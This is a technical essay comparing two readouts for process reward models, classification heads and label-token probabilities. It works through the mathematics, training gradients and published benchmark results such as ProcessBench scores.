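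Capital letters cause the same problem, since "yes" and "Yes" are usually different tokens. Dashes do too, because a hyphen, an en dash and a true minus sign look almost alike but are different characters. A scorer trained on one has learned nothing specific about the others.

Longer labels may span several tokens. The code on the model card for *dream prm math 7b* encodes "+" and "-" separately and takes the last token of each, which discards any start-of-text token. This is safe for those signs, but if a tokenizer splits "incorrect" into "in" and "correct", the same code takes "correct" as the token for the bad label, which may be the same token as the good label.

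The code in that model card also depends on how the chat template ends. It reads the logits at the fourth token from the end of the chat. This is correct if the chat ends with the label, an end-of-message token and a line break, because the label is then third from the end and the model predicts it from the position before. If a different template leaves out the final line break, the code reads one position too early. Math-Shepherd's code avoids this by searching for the marker's token ID, so the result does not depend on what follows the last step. It can still miss a step if the tokenizer merges the marker with neighbouring characters, but the software can detect this by comparing the number of scores with the number of steps.

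The most direct way to find the label's token number is to encode one complete training example and look at the label's position. The scoring code should use that number, not the one for the sign encoded by itself. Users can also check their code against published examples. If the Math-Shepherd scorer does not give about 0.996 and 0.024 for the last steps of the two egg solutions, the code is probably reading the wrong token or the wrong position.

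## Are the two readouts mathematically the same?

The two readouts compute the same kind of function. The two-token score is a linear classification head whose weight vector is the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix. The readouts can still train differently because they may start from different weights and use different losses.

### The two-token score as a linear head

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) describes next-token prediction as a classification problem with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Label-token prediction uses two of those classes.

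Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for "+" and "-". At the end of step $i$, the two logits are $u_+ \cdot h_i$ and $u_- \cdot h_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the two-token score by $e^{u_+ \cdot h_i}$ gives

$$s_i = \frac{e^{u_+\cdot h_i}}{e^{u_+\cdot h_i}+e^{u_-\cdot h_i}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_+-u_-)\cdot h_i}} = \sigma\big((u_+-u_-)\cdot h_i\big).$$

This is the formula for a linear head with $w = u_+ - u_-$ and $b = 0$. The same step reduces a two-output head to a single output, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) traces it to work by Bridle in 1990.

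The pens example shows the two routes side by side. The hidden states are again (1.0, 0.2) after Step 1 and (−0.8, 1.0) after Step 2. Suppose the rows are $u_+ = (3, 1)$ and $u_- = (1, 2)$:

| | Logit of "+" | Logit of "-" | Difference | Two-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Step 2 | −1.4 | 1.2 | −2.6 | 0.07 |

A linear head with weight (2, −1) and no bias gives 1.8 and −2.6 directly, so its scores are identical.

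Some software relies on this equivalence. Qwen3-Reranker uses the two-token score for "yes" and "no" to classify whether a document answers a search query. vLLM can convert such a model into a classifier without any training. Its loading code subtracts the output layer's "no" row from its "yes" row, stores the result as a head with one output and no bias, and deletes the output layer. The reason, according to vLLM's example script *Qwen3 Reranker*, is that the original model computes 151,669 logits but uses only two.

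Qwen's model card shows both forms of the score. For the question "What is the capital of China?", a sentence about Beijing gets a logit difference of 7.625 and a sentence about gravity gets −11.375. A sigmoid turns these into about 0.9995 and 0.00001.

Methods for inspecting one readout also work for the other. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studies reward models that have a linear head. It splits the hidden state into each layer's contribution and takes the dot product of each contribution with the head's weight. The same calculation works for a label-token scorer, with $u_+ - u_-$ as the weight.

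### What each readout can express

With one linear layer and a trainable backbone, the two readouts can express the same set of step scores. The derivation proves one direction, since it shows that every two-token score is the output of some linear head.

Conversely, label-token prediction can reproduce a linear head if training can change the rows for the label tokens. Setting $u_+ = w$ and $u_- = 0$ reproduces any linear head that has no bias. To reproduce a bias $b$, the backbone can keep one entry of the hidden state at 1 at every marker, and the weight on that entry then serves as $b$.

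If the output layer is frozen, the difference $d = u_+ - u_-$ is fixed and the backbone has to adapt to it. To match a head that computes $w \cdot h + b$, the backbone can output

$$h' = h + \frac{(w\cdot h + b) - d\cdot h}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d.$$

If $d$ is not zero, taking the dot product with $d$ gives the required $w \cdot h + b$. A real backbone can only approximate this. It ends in a rescaling that limits the length of the hidden state. A short $d$ therefore limits how far the score can move from 0.5, unless training also adjusts the rescaling.

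The result holds only if the backbone is trainable. If the backbone and output layer are both frozen, the label tokens give each step a fixed score, but the weight and bias of a new linear head can still be fitted to the labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has a two-layer head, which can separate some hidden states that no linear readout can. But its first layer and ReLU act as one more small layer at the end of the backbone, so the head differs from a linear readout in depth, not in the type of readout.

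A scorer with three label tokens, like the one Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K, matches a linear head with three outputs if the softmax covers only those tokens.

The plain probability of "+" has no equivalent linear head, because it also depends on the logits of every other token. It can therefore rank steps differently from the two-token score. Suppose the model assigns "+" a probability of 0.40 and "-" a probability of 0.05 at one step, and 0.60 and 0.30 at another. The two-token scores are 0.89 and 0.67, so the first step ranks higher, whereas the plain probability of "+" ranks the second step higher.

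### What the full-vocabulary loss adds

A classification head and a pair of label tokens can produce the same score but have different losses. The head's two-class loss depends only on this score, while the standard language-model loss depends on the correct label token's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary.

Let $M = p(+) + p(-)$ be the total probability of the two label tokens. For a good step, the correct token is "+", and the full-vocabulary loss splits into two parts:

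$$-\log p(+) = -\log\frac{p(+)}{p(+)+p(-)} - \log\big(p(+)+p(-)\big) = -\log s - \log M.$$

For a bad step, $1-s$ replaces $s$ in the loss. In both cases, the full-vocabulary loss is the two-token loss plus $-\log M$.

Suppose the logits at the end of a good step are 4 for "+" and 2 for "-", and the exponentials of all other logits add up to $e^5$. The exponentials are then about 54.6 for "+", 7.4 for "-" and 148.4 for the rest, with a total of 210.4.

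| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token score | 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) | 0.881 |
| Full probability of "+" | 54.6 / 210.4 | 0.26 |
| Total label probability $M$ | (54.6 + 7.4) / 210.4 | 0.29 |
| Two-token loss | −log 0.881 | 0.13 |
| $-\log M$ | −log 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Full-vocabulary loss | −log 0.26 | 1.35 |

The scorer already gives the correct label more probability than the wrong one, but its full-vocabulary loss is ten times the two-token loss. The extra 1.22 comes from probability on tokens that are not labels. If the step were bad, the loss would be 3.35, with 2.13 coming from favoring the wrong label and the same 1.22 from the non-label tokens.

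Minimising $-\log M$ teaches the model to put a label in this position. This matters if the model has to write its verdict, but the two-token score does not depend on $M$. Early in training, much of the loss may come from the format of the answer. Once the labels hold 99% of the probability, $-\log M$ is about 0.01 and the two losses are almost equal.

$-\log M$ has the same value for either label, but its gradient widens the gap between the two logits because it raises them in proportion to their current shares, here 0.881 and 0.119. Suppose the logits could move freely and took one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. If the reasoning step is good, the gap of 2 grows by 0.24 under the two-token loss and by 0.78 under the full-vocabulary loss. If the reasoning step is bad, the gap shrinks by 1.76 and 1.22 respectively. In this example, the full-vocabulary loss therefore reinforces a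 correct verdict faster but corrects a wrong one about 30% more slowly.

A designer can remove the difference by applying the softmax to the two label logits during training as well as at test time. The loss is then exactly that of a classification head, but it does not train the model to be likely to write a label.

### The gradient that reaches the backbone

The backbone learns from step labels only through the readout. Zucchet and colleagues note that the linear layer at the end of a language model affects all the gradients that flow back into the backbone. For a step score, the effect has a simple form. With label $y$, the slope of the two-class loss with respect to the logit is $s - y$. The logit is $w \cdot h + b$, so its slope with respect to the hidden state is $w$. Multiplying the two gives

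$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (s-y)\,w.$$

The error $s - y$ sets the sign and part of the size of the gradient with respect to the hidden state, and the readout weight $w$ sets its direction. Training moves the hidden state against this gradient, so the hidden states of good steps move along $w$ and those of bad steps move the opposite way. The starting value of $w$ therefore determines which features of the hidden state the first updates change.

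The table compares three starting weights on the pens solution, with all biases at zero:

| Starting weight | Scores for Steps 1 and 2 | Gradient at Step 1 | Gradient at Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: (0.3, 0.5) | 0.60, 0.56 | (−0.12, −0.20) | (0.17, 0.28) |
| Zero: (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pretrained: (2, −1) | 0.86, 0.07 | (−0.28, 0.14) | (0.14, −0.07) |

Because the weight starts out random, the first gradients it passes to the backbone point in an arbitrary direction. The backbone can learn to separate good and bad steps along that direction, and the weight also changes during training. But the first updates may alter features that were already useful.

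With a zero weight, no gradient reaches the backbone, so the first update changes only the head. With the learning rate of 2 from the earlier example, the weight becomes (0.9, −0.4). At the second update, the gradient at Step 1 is (−0.28, 0.12), almost the same as with the pretrained weight. The backbone starts learning one update late, but in a direction that comes from the labelled steps.

The pretrained weight gives good scores here because the example assumes that the two label rows already separate correct steps from incorrect ones, so the backbone needs only small changes. Real label tokens may separate them less well, for instance if "+" mainly signals that a sum continues. A poor pretrained weight can be worse than a random one. In a text-classification experiment in *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023), label words assigned to the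 wrong classes did worse than new words with random vectors.

A classification head can also start from pretrained weights if a designer copies $u_+ - u_-$ into it before training. *Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2024) describes a similar method, WARP, which gives each class its own trainable vector, initialized from the embedding of a label word.

Two readouts with the same starting weight can learn at different speeds. In a head with one output, a gradient step changes the single weight vector by $-\eta(s-y)h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With label tokens and the two-token loss, the same step changes $u_+$ by that amount and $u_-$ by the opposite amount, so their difference changes twice as much. Under plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate for the two rows would make their difference change as fast as the head's weight vector. The gradient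 reaching the backbone would still be the same for both readouts.

### The prompt and the rest of the output layer

Label-token scorers often use a prompt that describes the task, such as "Does this step contain an error?" The prompt is part of the backbone's input, so it changes the hidden state, but it does not change the readout. After vLLM converts Qwen3-Reranker into a classifier, the input still includes the instruction to judge the document and answer only "yes" or "no", even though the model no longer has the output layer needed to generate either word.

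A new head can also use a prompt. *Clinical Prompt Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2022) describes a "soft verbalizer", which replaces the original output layer with one trained vector per class but keeps the prompt. Comparing a prompted label-token scorer with an unprompted head therefore mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the readout.

The prompt and the pretrained weight work best together. The difference between the rows for "yes" and "no" separates two possible answers to a question. If the input ends with a line of arithmetic and no question, the model's hidden state is unlikely to line up with that direction.

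Label tokens also share the output layer with the rest of the vocabulary. With the full-vocabulary loss, every labelled step changes every token's row in that layer, because the loss lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to its probability. If the model still has to write text, changes to the "+" row also affect where it writes plus signs in ordinary arithmetic. A separate head avoids this side effect, but training the backbone can harm the model's writing with either readout.

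Freezing the output layer prevents these changes to its rows. The weight $u_+ - u_-$ keeps its pretrained value, and training updates only the backbone.

### A head with only two new parameters

A verifier from 2021 falls between the two designs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, reserve one special token in the vocabulary for scoring. Their scalar head multiplies the logit of that token by a trainable number, the gain, and adds another, the bias:

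$$\hat{y} = g\,(u_r\cdot h) + b,$$

where $u_r$ is the reserved token's row in the unembedding matrix. In form, this is a linear head with weight $g\,u_r$ and bias $b$. It adds two parameters to the model, whereas a new linear head on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would add 3,585. The logits of all other tokens remain available for language modelling.

The reserved token lets the head use part of the existing output layer, but the head's initial verdicts may not be useful. Unlike "yes" or "correct", the token has no ordinary meaning that the model could have learned from text.

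Using a single logit also differs from using the gap between two. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the language model's probabilities and the two-token score unchanged, but it changes the single logit $u_r \cdot h$. Language modelling therefore doesn't determine the level of a single logit, which may be far from the range that a score needs, though the gain and bias can correct for this. The gain also multiplies the gradient that reaches the backbone, so a gain of zero would block that gradient.

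This verifier scores whole solutions, although it makes a prediction after every token. Its labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct. In the pens solution, which ends with the wrong answer, 15, the label would be 0 even for the tokens of the correct first step.

Cobbe and colleagues train the verifier on scoring and language modelling together, with equal amounts of data and equal weight for the two losses. In their experiments, this worked better than training on scoring alone. They suggest that modelling the language in the solutions better helps the verifier distinguish between them. The result supports keeping the language-modelling task during training, but it doesn't show whether the gain-and-bias head is better than a separate head, because a separate head could also be trained on both tasks.

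They also tried two losses for the score itself. Their standard choice was squared error, and replacing it with cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

Other work has reused the idea. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) tests a classifier that identifies which next tokens a model should avoid. The classifier multiplies the language model's logits for all tokens by one shared scale, adds one shared bias, and applies a sigmoid, so it again adds only two parameters. The classifier baseline in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) also uses the logit of a special token.

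### Newly added label tokens

When the label tokens are new, like `<+>` and `<->` in PathFinder-PRM, the scorer's starting weight depends on how the software initializes their rows in the output matrix. This weight is usually close to the random or zero starting weight of a new classification head.

PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, sets each new token's row to the mean of all existing rows, according to its documentation for *resize_token_embeddings*. Two label tokens added this way start with identical rows, so the difference between the rows is zero and every two-token score is initially 0.5, as with a zero head.

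The first update also separates the rows in the same way. Under the full-vocabulary loss, a good step pulls the `<+>` row towards the step's hidden state, and a bad step does the same to the `<->` row. Both tokens start with almost no probability, so the pulls are nearly equal in strength. For the pens solution, the difference between the rows becomes a multiple of (1.0, 0.2) − (−0.8, 1.0) = (1.8, −0.8). This is the same direction as (0.9, −0.4), the weight of a zero-initialized head after its first update.

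The new tokens still differ from a head because their total probability $M$ starts close to zero. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, proves that a new token whose row is the mean of $n$ existing rows has a probability of at most about $1/n$. With the Qwen model's 152,064-token vocabulary, two labels initialized this way start with $-\log M$ of at least 11.2, while the two-token loss is 0.69. At first, nearly all of the full-vocabulary loss therefore comes from the low probability of producing either label.

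The rows can still be trained despite this low probability. Hewitt shows that the gradient for the correct token's row is, up to sign, the hidden state multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. As $p$ approaches zero, the gradient's length approaches that of the hidden state.

Small random rows can cause the opposite problem. Their logits start near 0, but in some pretrained models the logits of all existing tokens are large negative numbers, so the new tokens take almost all of the probability at every position. After Hewitt added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the smallest version of GPT-2 in this way, the model continued a sentence about dogs with only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". GPT-2 Large did not have this problem.

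For a scorer, such a start makes $-\log M$ small at the markers because the labels already have nearly all the probability, but the verdict is still random. If the model also has to write text, training must first lower the probability of the label tokens everywhere they don't belong. To give new tokens a pretrained start, a designer can copy the rows for "correct" and "incorrect" into theirs, provided each word is a single token.

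### Tied input and output embeddings

Some language models tie their embeddings, meaning they use one matrix both to look up input tokens and to compute output logits. In these models, $u_+$ is also the vector that represents "+" in the input. The two readouts are still equivalent, because the derivation doesn't depend on where the rows come from.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the two matrices, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the tied models, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among the untied ones.

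In a tied model, training a label token's output row also changes that token's input vector. If "+" is a label, each update from a step score can slightly alter the input vector for the plus sign in "12 + 2 = 15". Using a rare token as the label avoids most of this interference because it rarely occurs in solutions. A separate classification head avoids it completely because its weight is not in the shared matrix. Freezing the output layer also works, but it freezes the input vectors too.

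Lopardo and colleagues found that the output purpose dominates in tied matrices, which suggests that tying does not much weaken the pretrained starting weight, even though each row has to serve two purposes. They fitted a linear map between the matrices of tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, then measured how similar their vectors were. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. A comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

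They attribute this to the early stages of training, when the gradients from the output side are much larger than those from the input side. In a tied model, $u_+ - u_-$ should therefore still behave mainly like a difference between output rows. The experiments measured the matrices as a whole, so they don't show how well any particular pair of label tokens separates good steps from bad ones.

vLLM's conversion also works with tied models. The code uses the input matrix as the output layer, subtracts the two label rows and stores the difference as a separate head. At that point the scores are the same as before, apart from rounding. Any later training of the head changes only this copy, so the model continues to read "yes" and "no" in the same way unless training also changes its input vectors.

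## Do published step scorers show that one readout is more accurate?

Published step scorers do not show that one readout is more accurate. Both readouts appear among the strong scorers and among the weak ones, and the scorers also differ in backbone, data or labels. To settle the question, researchers could train one backbone twice on the same labelled steps, once with a new head and once with a pair of label tokens, and read both versions at the same marker token. A literature search found no such experiment on step scorers, though one may exist.

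The closest controlled test changes which hidden states the readout uses. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of a causal PRM trained with otherwise identical protocols. One averages the hidden states over the whole solution, and the other uses only the last one. Averaging gives a ROC-AUC of 0.615, and the last state gives 0.727. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scorer ranks a random good example above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaging includes vectors from earlier positions, which a causal model computes without the later text. A fair test of heads against label tokens would therefore also have to use the same reading position for both.

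### How far the labels alone move the score

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different labels, using the same two-layer head on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The average ProcessBench F1 was 28.9 with Math-Shepherd's data, about 445,000 examples whose labels came from sampling, and 56.5 with PRM800K. The gap was 6 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 31 to 37 points on the benchmark's three harder parts.

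Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter scorer has the same kind of head and reached 73.5. The team kept a solution in its training data only if the sampled labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. The worst and best of these scorers differ by 45 points, though they all use the same readout.

Other published scorers fit the same pattern. Math-Shepherd's scorer and the two RLHFlow scorers by Xiong and colleagues all use label tokens and sampled labels, and they score close to Qwen's head trained on Math-Shepherd data. Pala and colleagues list two more. Math-psa, from *OpenR* (2024), predicts a positive or negative token after each step and was trained on a mixture of human and automatic labels. ReasonEval-7B has a value head and was trained on PRM800K.

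| Scorer | Readout | Step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek solutions | Label tokens | Sampled | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral solutions | Label tokens | Sampled | 28.4 |
| Qwen head, Math-Shepherd data | Head | Sampled | 28.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | Label tokens | Sampled | 31.5 |
| Math-psa | Label tokens | Human and automatic | 40.3 |
| ReasonEval-7B | Head | Human | 41.0 |
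| Qwen head, PRM800K | Head | Human | 56.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | Label tokens | Human and automatic | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Head | Sampled, confirmed by a judge | 73.5 |

The four lowest-scoring models were all trained on unchecked sampled labels. Labels don't explain every difference, though, because ReasonEval-7B and Qwen's PRM800K scorer both use a classification head and were trained on human labels, yet their scores differ by 15.5 points.

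Two rows share their training data: the published Math-Shepherd scorer, with label tokens on a Mistral backbone, and Qwen's head trained on Math-Shepherd data. The label-token scorer leads by 2.6 points. But that lead depends on how the benchmark combines its two accuracies:

| Part of ProcessBench | Label tokens: flawed / correct (%) | F1 | Head: flawed / correct (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
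| GSM8K | 32.4 / 91.7 | 47.9 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 62.5 |
| MATH | 18.0 / 82.0 | 29.5 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 31.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.0 / 71.1 | 24.8 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 14.2 / 73.0 | 23.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 | 7.7 |

On the two harder parts, the head's F1 is low because it rarely finds the error. A plain average of the two accuracies would put the head ahead on all four parts, and by 57.3 to 49.7 overall. But a scorer that never reported an error would get 50 on that measure. A different cut-off would also change every number in the table. So even with shared data, and ignoring the difference in backbone, these results don't show which scorer is better at telling good steps from bad ones.

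The readouts differ even less in best-of-8 accuracy. In the same paper, the three label-token scorers averaged between 64.2% and 64.9%, and Qwen's two classification heads averaged 64.3% when trained on Math-Shepherd data and 64.9% when trained on PRM800K. All five scorers did worse than majority voting.

### PathFinder-PRM

PathFinder-PRM, the scorer with the new label tokens `<+>` and `<->`, comes closest to allowing a usable comparison, because Pala and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the same model Qwen used for its 7-billion-parameter scorers.

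PathFinder-PRM scores each step in two passes. In the first pass, the words "Math" and "Consistency" follow the step, each with a mask token after it, and the model predicts a label at each mask. A math error is a faulty calculation or a misused formula, and a consistency error is a conflict with the problem or an earlier step. Neither predicted label can influence the other, because both positions hold masks. In the second pass, the two predicted labels replace the masks, and the model predicts a third label for overall correctness. The step score is the probability of `<+>` for this third label. For "12 + 2 = 15" in the pens solution, the first pass should give `<->` for math and `<+>` for consistency, because the step uses the right numbers but adds them wrongly.

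PathFinder-PRM, trained on about 400,000 samples, mostly from PRM800K, scored 69.5 on ProcessBench, four points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It scored higher than the Qwen model, 67.7 to 65.5, on PRMBench, which has 6,216 problems and tests for subtler faults, such as redundant steps and circular logic.

Pala and colleagues then removed parts of the design. Merging the two error types into one lowered the ProcessBench score from 69.5 to 67.0, and dropping the first pass lowered it to 67.6. With PRM800K as the only data, dropping the first pass lowered the score only slightly, from 65.2 to 64.9. These ablations measure how much naming the type of error helps, but they don't test the readout because every version uses the same two label tokens.

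The version without the first pass is still useful here, since it does the same job as Qwen's PRM800K scorer. Each makes a single judgement per step, one with label tokens and the other with a head. In the search test, the scorer picks the best of eight proposed steps at each point while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes a solution:

| Test | Qwen head, PRM800K | PathFinder-PRM, single verdict, PRM800K |
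|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| PRMBench score | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Reward-guided search accuracy (%) | 43.8 | 45.0 |

Label tokens score higher on all three tests, and this is the best published evidence in their favour. But the training data differed. Pala and colleagues used about 350,000 samples, against 264,000 for Qwen. They also had a DeepSeek model re-examine the steps that humans had marked wrong, and discarded those in which it found no fault. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of filtering can help a lot. They got a much better ProcessBench score by training on only the 40% of samples where the sampled labels and the judge agreed than by training on all of the sampled labels.

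Different treatment of PRM800K's neutral steps could also affect the scores. PathFinder's correctness category counts these steps as bad, which teaches the scorer to reject more steps. If Qwen's version learned to accept them, it would be less strict, and F1 is very sensitive to strictness. On Omni-MATH, Qwen's scorer had accuracies of 29.8% on flawed solutions and 86.1% on correct ones, which gives an F1 of 44.3. A stricter scorer with accuracies of 48% and 68% would have the same plain average of 58%, but an F1 of 56.3. PathFinder's single-verdict version had an F1 of 58.0 on Omni-MATH, so strictness alone could account for most of the gap.

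The PathFinder paper's table gives the average for Qwen's PRM800K scorer as 58.5, but the four parts average 56.5, as in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The lead of the full PRM800K-only version is therefore 8.7 points, not the 6.7 that Pala and colleagues state. They also say that PathFinder-PRM used less than a third as much data as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they say was trained on about 1.5 million samples. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives about 344,000 for the same model, which would be fewer than PathFinder's 400,000.

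### What written critiques change

GenPRM writes an analysis of each step, writes and runs Python code to check it, and then uses the probability of "Yes" as the step score. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a "direct" version that predicts "Yes" or "No" without writing anything first. Both versions used the same 23,000 training examples and the original output layer.

The direct version scored 60.0 on ProcessBench and GenPRM scored 75.2. Averaging over eight critiques raised GenPRM's score to 80.5. The longer preprint, *GenPRM* (2025), reports that a single critique added between 13 and 18 points on every part of the benchmark. Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. With eight critiques, a version trained only on analyses scored 78.8, while one trained only on code scored 69.6 even when it could run the code.

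All the versions use a "Yes" token as the readout, so these gains are evidence for critiques, not for label tokens. Zhao and colleagues conclude that GenPRM outperforms "classification-based" PRMs, but their diagram puts both value heads and the direct Yes/No version in that category. They did not train a value head on the 23,000 examples, so they cannot compare the two readouts on the same training data. The direct version scores 3.5 points more than Qwen's PRM800K head with less than a tenth of the samples, but its backbone is a DeepSeek reasoning model and its labels come from a different method.

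Critiques don't always help. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained two verifiers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. The other writes its reasons before each verdict. The training labels came from a larger Qwen model, and the team tried six ways of producing them, with about 63,000 examples for each:

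| How the larger model produced the labels | Verdicts only (F1) | Reasons first (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then self-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks with a vote, then self-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the reference answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Writing reasons lowered the ProcessBench score in all six cases, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Both verifiers give their verdicts as ordinary words, so the readout is again the same. The backbone may explain the contrast with GenPRM, which started from a model already trained to reason at length. Rahman and colleagues used one that was not, and they suggest a reasoning model might do better. GenPRM also ran code, which may be part of the explanation.

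The result changed when Rahman and colleagues used the verifiers as a reward for training another model. That model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 44.1% with the verdicts-only verifier and to 47.4% with the one that gives reasons. This is consistent with the ProcessBench result, because the reward was the verdict on the whole solution, while ProcessBench tests finding the first wrong step. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each, and the difference on them was one problem.

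The verdicts-only verifier, at 67.5, also beats Qwen's PRM800K head by 11 points. But the verifier is twice as large, and it reads the entire solution before judging the first step. A causal scorer whose score is read at a marker can use only the text up to that marker.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a critique-writing verifier with a discriminative PRM on the same backbone. The critique writer did better on ProcessBench, although it was trained on 8,000 step labels and the discriminative PRM on 712,000. But the two models also differ in their training data and in whether they write out reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the readout either.

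### Beyond mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared four kinds of verifier on shared backbones. The two discriminative verifiers gave a score directly, and the two generative ones wrote a critique first. In each pair, one verifier judged the whole solution and the other judged each step.

In mathematics, with PRM800K as training data, the generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones in best-of-N. The ranking was different on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 14 fields, including law and health. The generative verifier of whole solutions was the best of the four on that benchmark, the generative step verifier was not competitive, and the two discriminative verifiers performed about equally well.

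Both generative verifiers use the two-token score for "Yes" and "No", yet one was the strongest verifier in the experiment and the other was uncompetitive.

Lee and colleagues trace part of the failure to how the training data was selected. They kept a critique for the step verifier only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so the filter removed many of them, leaving 94,156 critiques for the step verifier, compared with 171,780 for the whole-solution verifier. The test solutions were much longer than those used to train the step verifier, and it did worse in the fields where this difference in length was larger.

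A second cause is that both step verifiers, discriminative and generative, tend to reject solutions that contain a wrong step but recover and reach the right answer. The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that for both verifiers the error of a combined step score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

Even when generative PRMs beat discriminative ones, both may use label tokens. Lee and colleagues call *VersaPRM* (2025) discriminative, although it takes the logits of "+" and "-" at a marker made of four line breaks, and Pala and colleagues also call PathFinder-PRM discriminative.

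### Readouts in recent scorers

Recent scorers differ in which readout they use. *ContextPRM* (2025) describes the typical PRM as a classifier trained on the logits of "+" and "-". In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the new scorer and three of the retrained baselines have a randomly initialised two-layer head, and a fourth baseline has a linear value head. The 2026 scorer for bug-exposing tests uses a label token. These choices are not evidence about accuracy, since a team may simply have kept the readout from the code or earlier paper it built on.

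*The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes Math-Shepherd, whose original scorer used "+" and "-", among its retrained baselines. In that paper, "Math-Shepherd" refers to a way of labelling steps, but in the ProcessBench table above it refers to a particular label-token model. Anyone who combines rows from different papers could easily credit a result to the wrong readout.

Some recent scorers use no step labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) takes a reward model trained on whole solutions and scores each step by how much the model's output changes from the end of the previous step. This method reached 44.9 on ProcessBench with mathematical training data, more than Math-Shepherd or either RLHFlow scorer. The same design reached only 23.7 when the model was trained on a general data set.

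Gadetsky and colleagues come close to a direct comparison on one backbone, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their PRM scores solutions jointly with a two-layer head. It is up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error than a baseline that scores one solution at a time, using the model's "+" and "-" probabilities without further training. They credit joint scoring for the gain, but training the head may also have contributed.

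## What do side-by-side comparisons on other judging tasks show?

Neither method was consistently better on other judging tasks. Label tokens did slightly better than heads at judging summaries and whole solutions. Heads did better on multiple-choice questions when the model was very small, and a study of patent classification found no significant difference. Most of the gaps are 3 points or less, and they are hard to attribute to the choice between heads and label tokens because the two versions usually also differed in their prompt, loss or training settings.

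The studies are still useful because most of them trained both readouts on the same backbone and data, and no published pair of step scorers was trained that way.

### Small leads for label tokens

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, trained reward models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They fine-tuned OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 human comparisons. One version replaced the output layer with a head that outputs a single number for each summary. The second took one summary at a time, followed by a question about whether it was excellent, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The third took both summaries together and output "A" or "B".

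| Version | Accuracy on 500 validation pairs (%) | Accuracy on 200 development pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 71.8 ± 2.0 | 68.5 ± 3.2 |
| "Yes" or "No", one summary at a time | 73.4 ± 1.9 | 69.5 ± 3.2 |
| "A" or "B", both summaries together | 72.6 ± 1.9 | 66.5 ± 3.3 |

The "Yes"/"No" version beat the head by 8 pairs out of 500 on one set and by 2 out of 200 on the other. Both leads are smaller than the reported standard errors. All versions judged the same pairs, so a paired test could have detected a smaller difference than these standard errors suggest, but the paper does not report one. The "A"/"B" version beat the head on one set and lost to it on the other.

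Scheurer and colleagues trained each OPT model for up to 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and also used the validation pairs to pick the best version. This tends to inflate the accuracies in the first column, possibly by different amounts.

The losses differed too. A head for preferences usually learns from the gap between two scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}).$$

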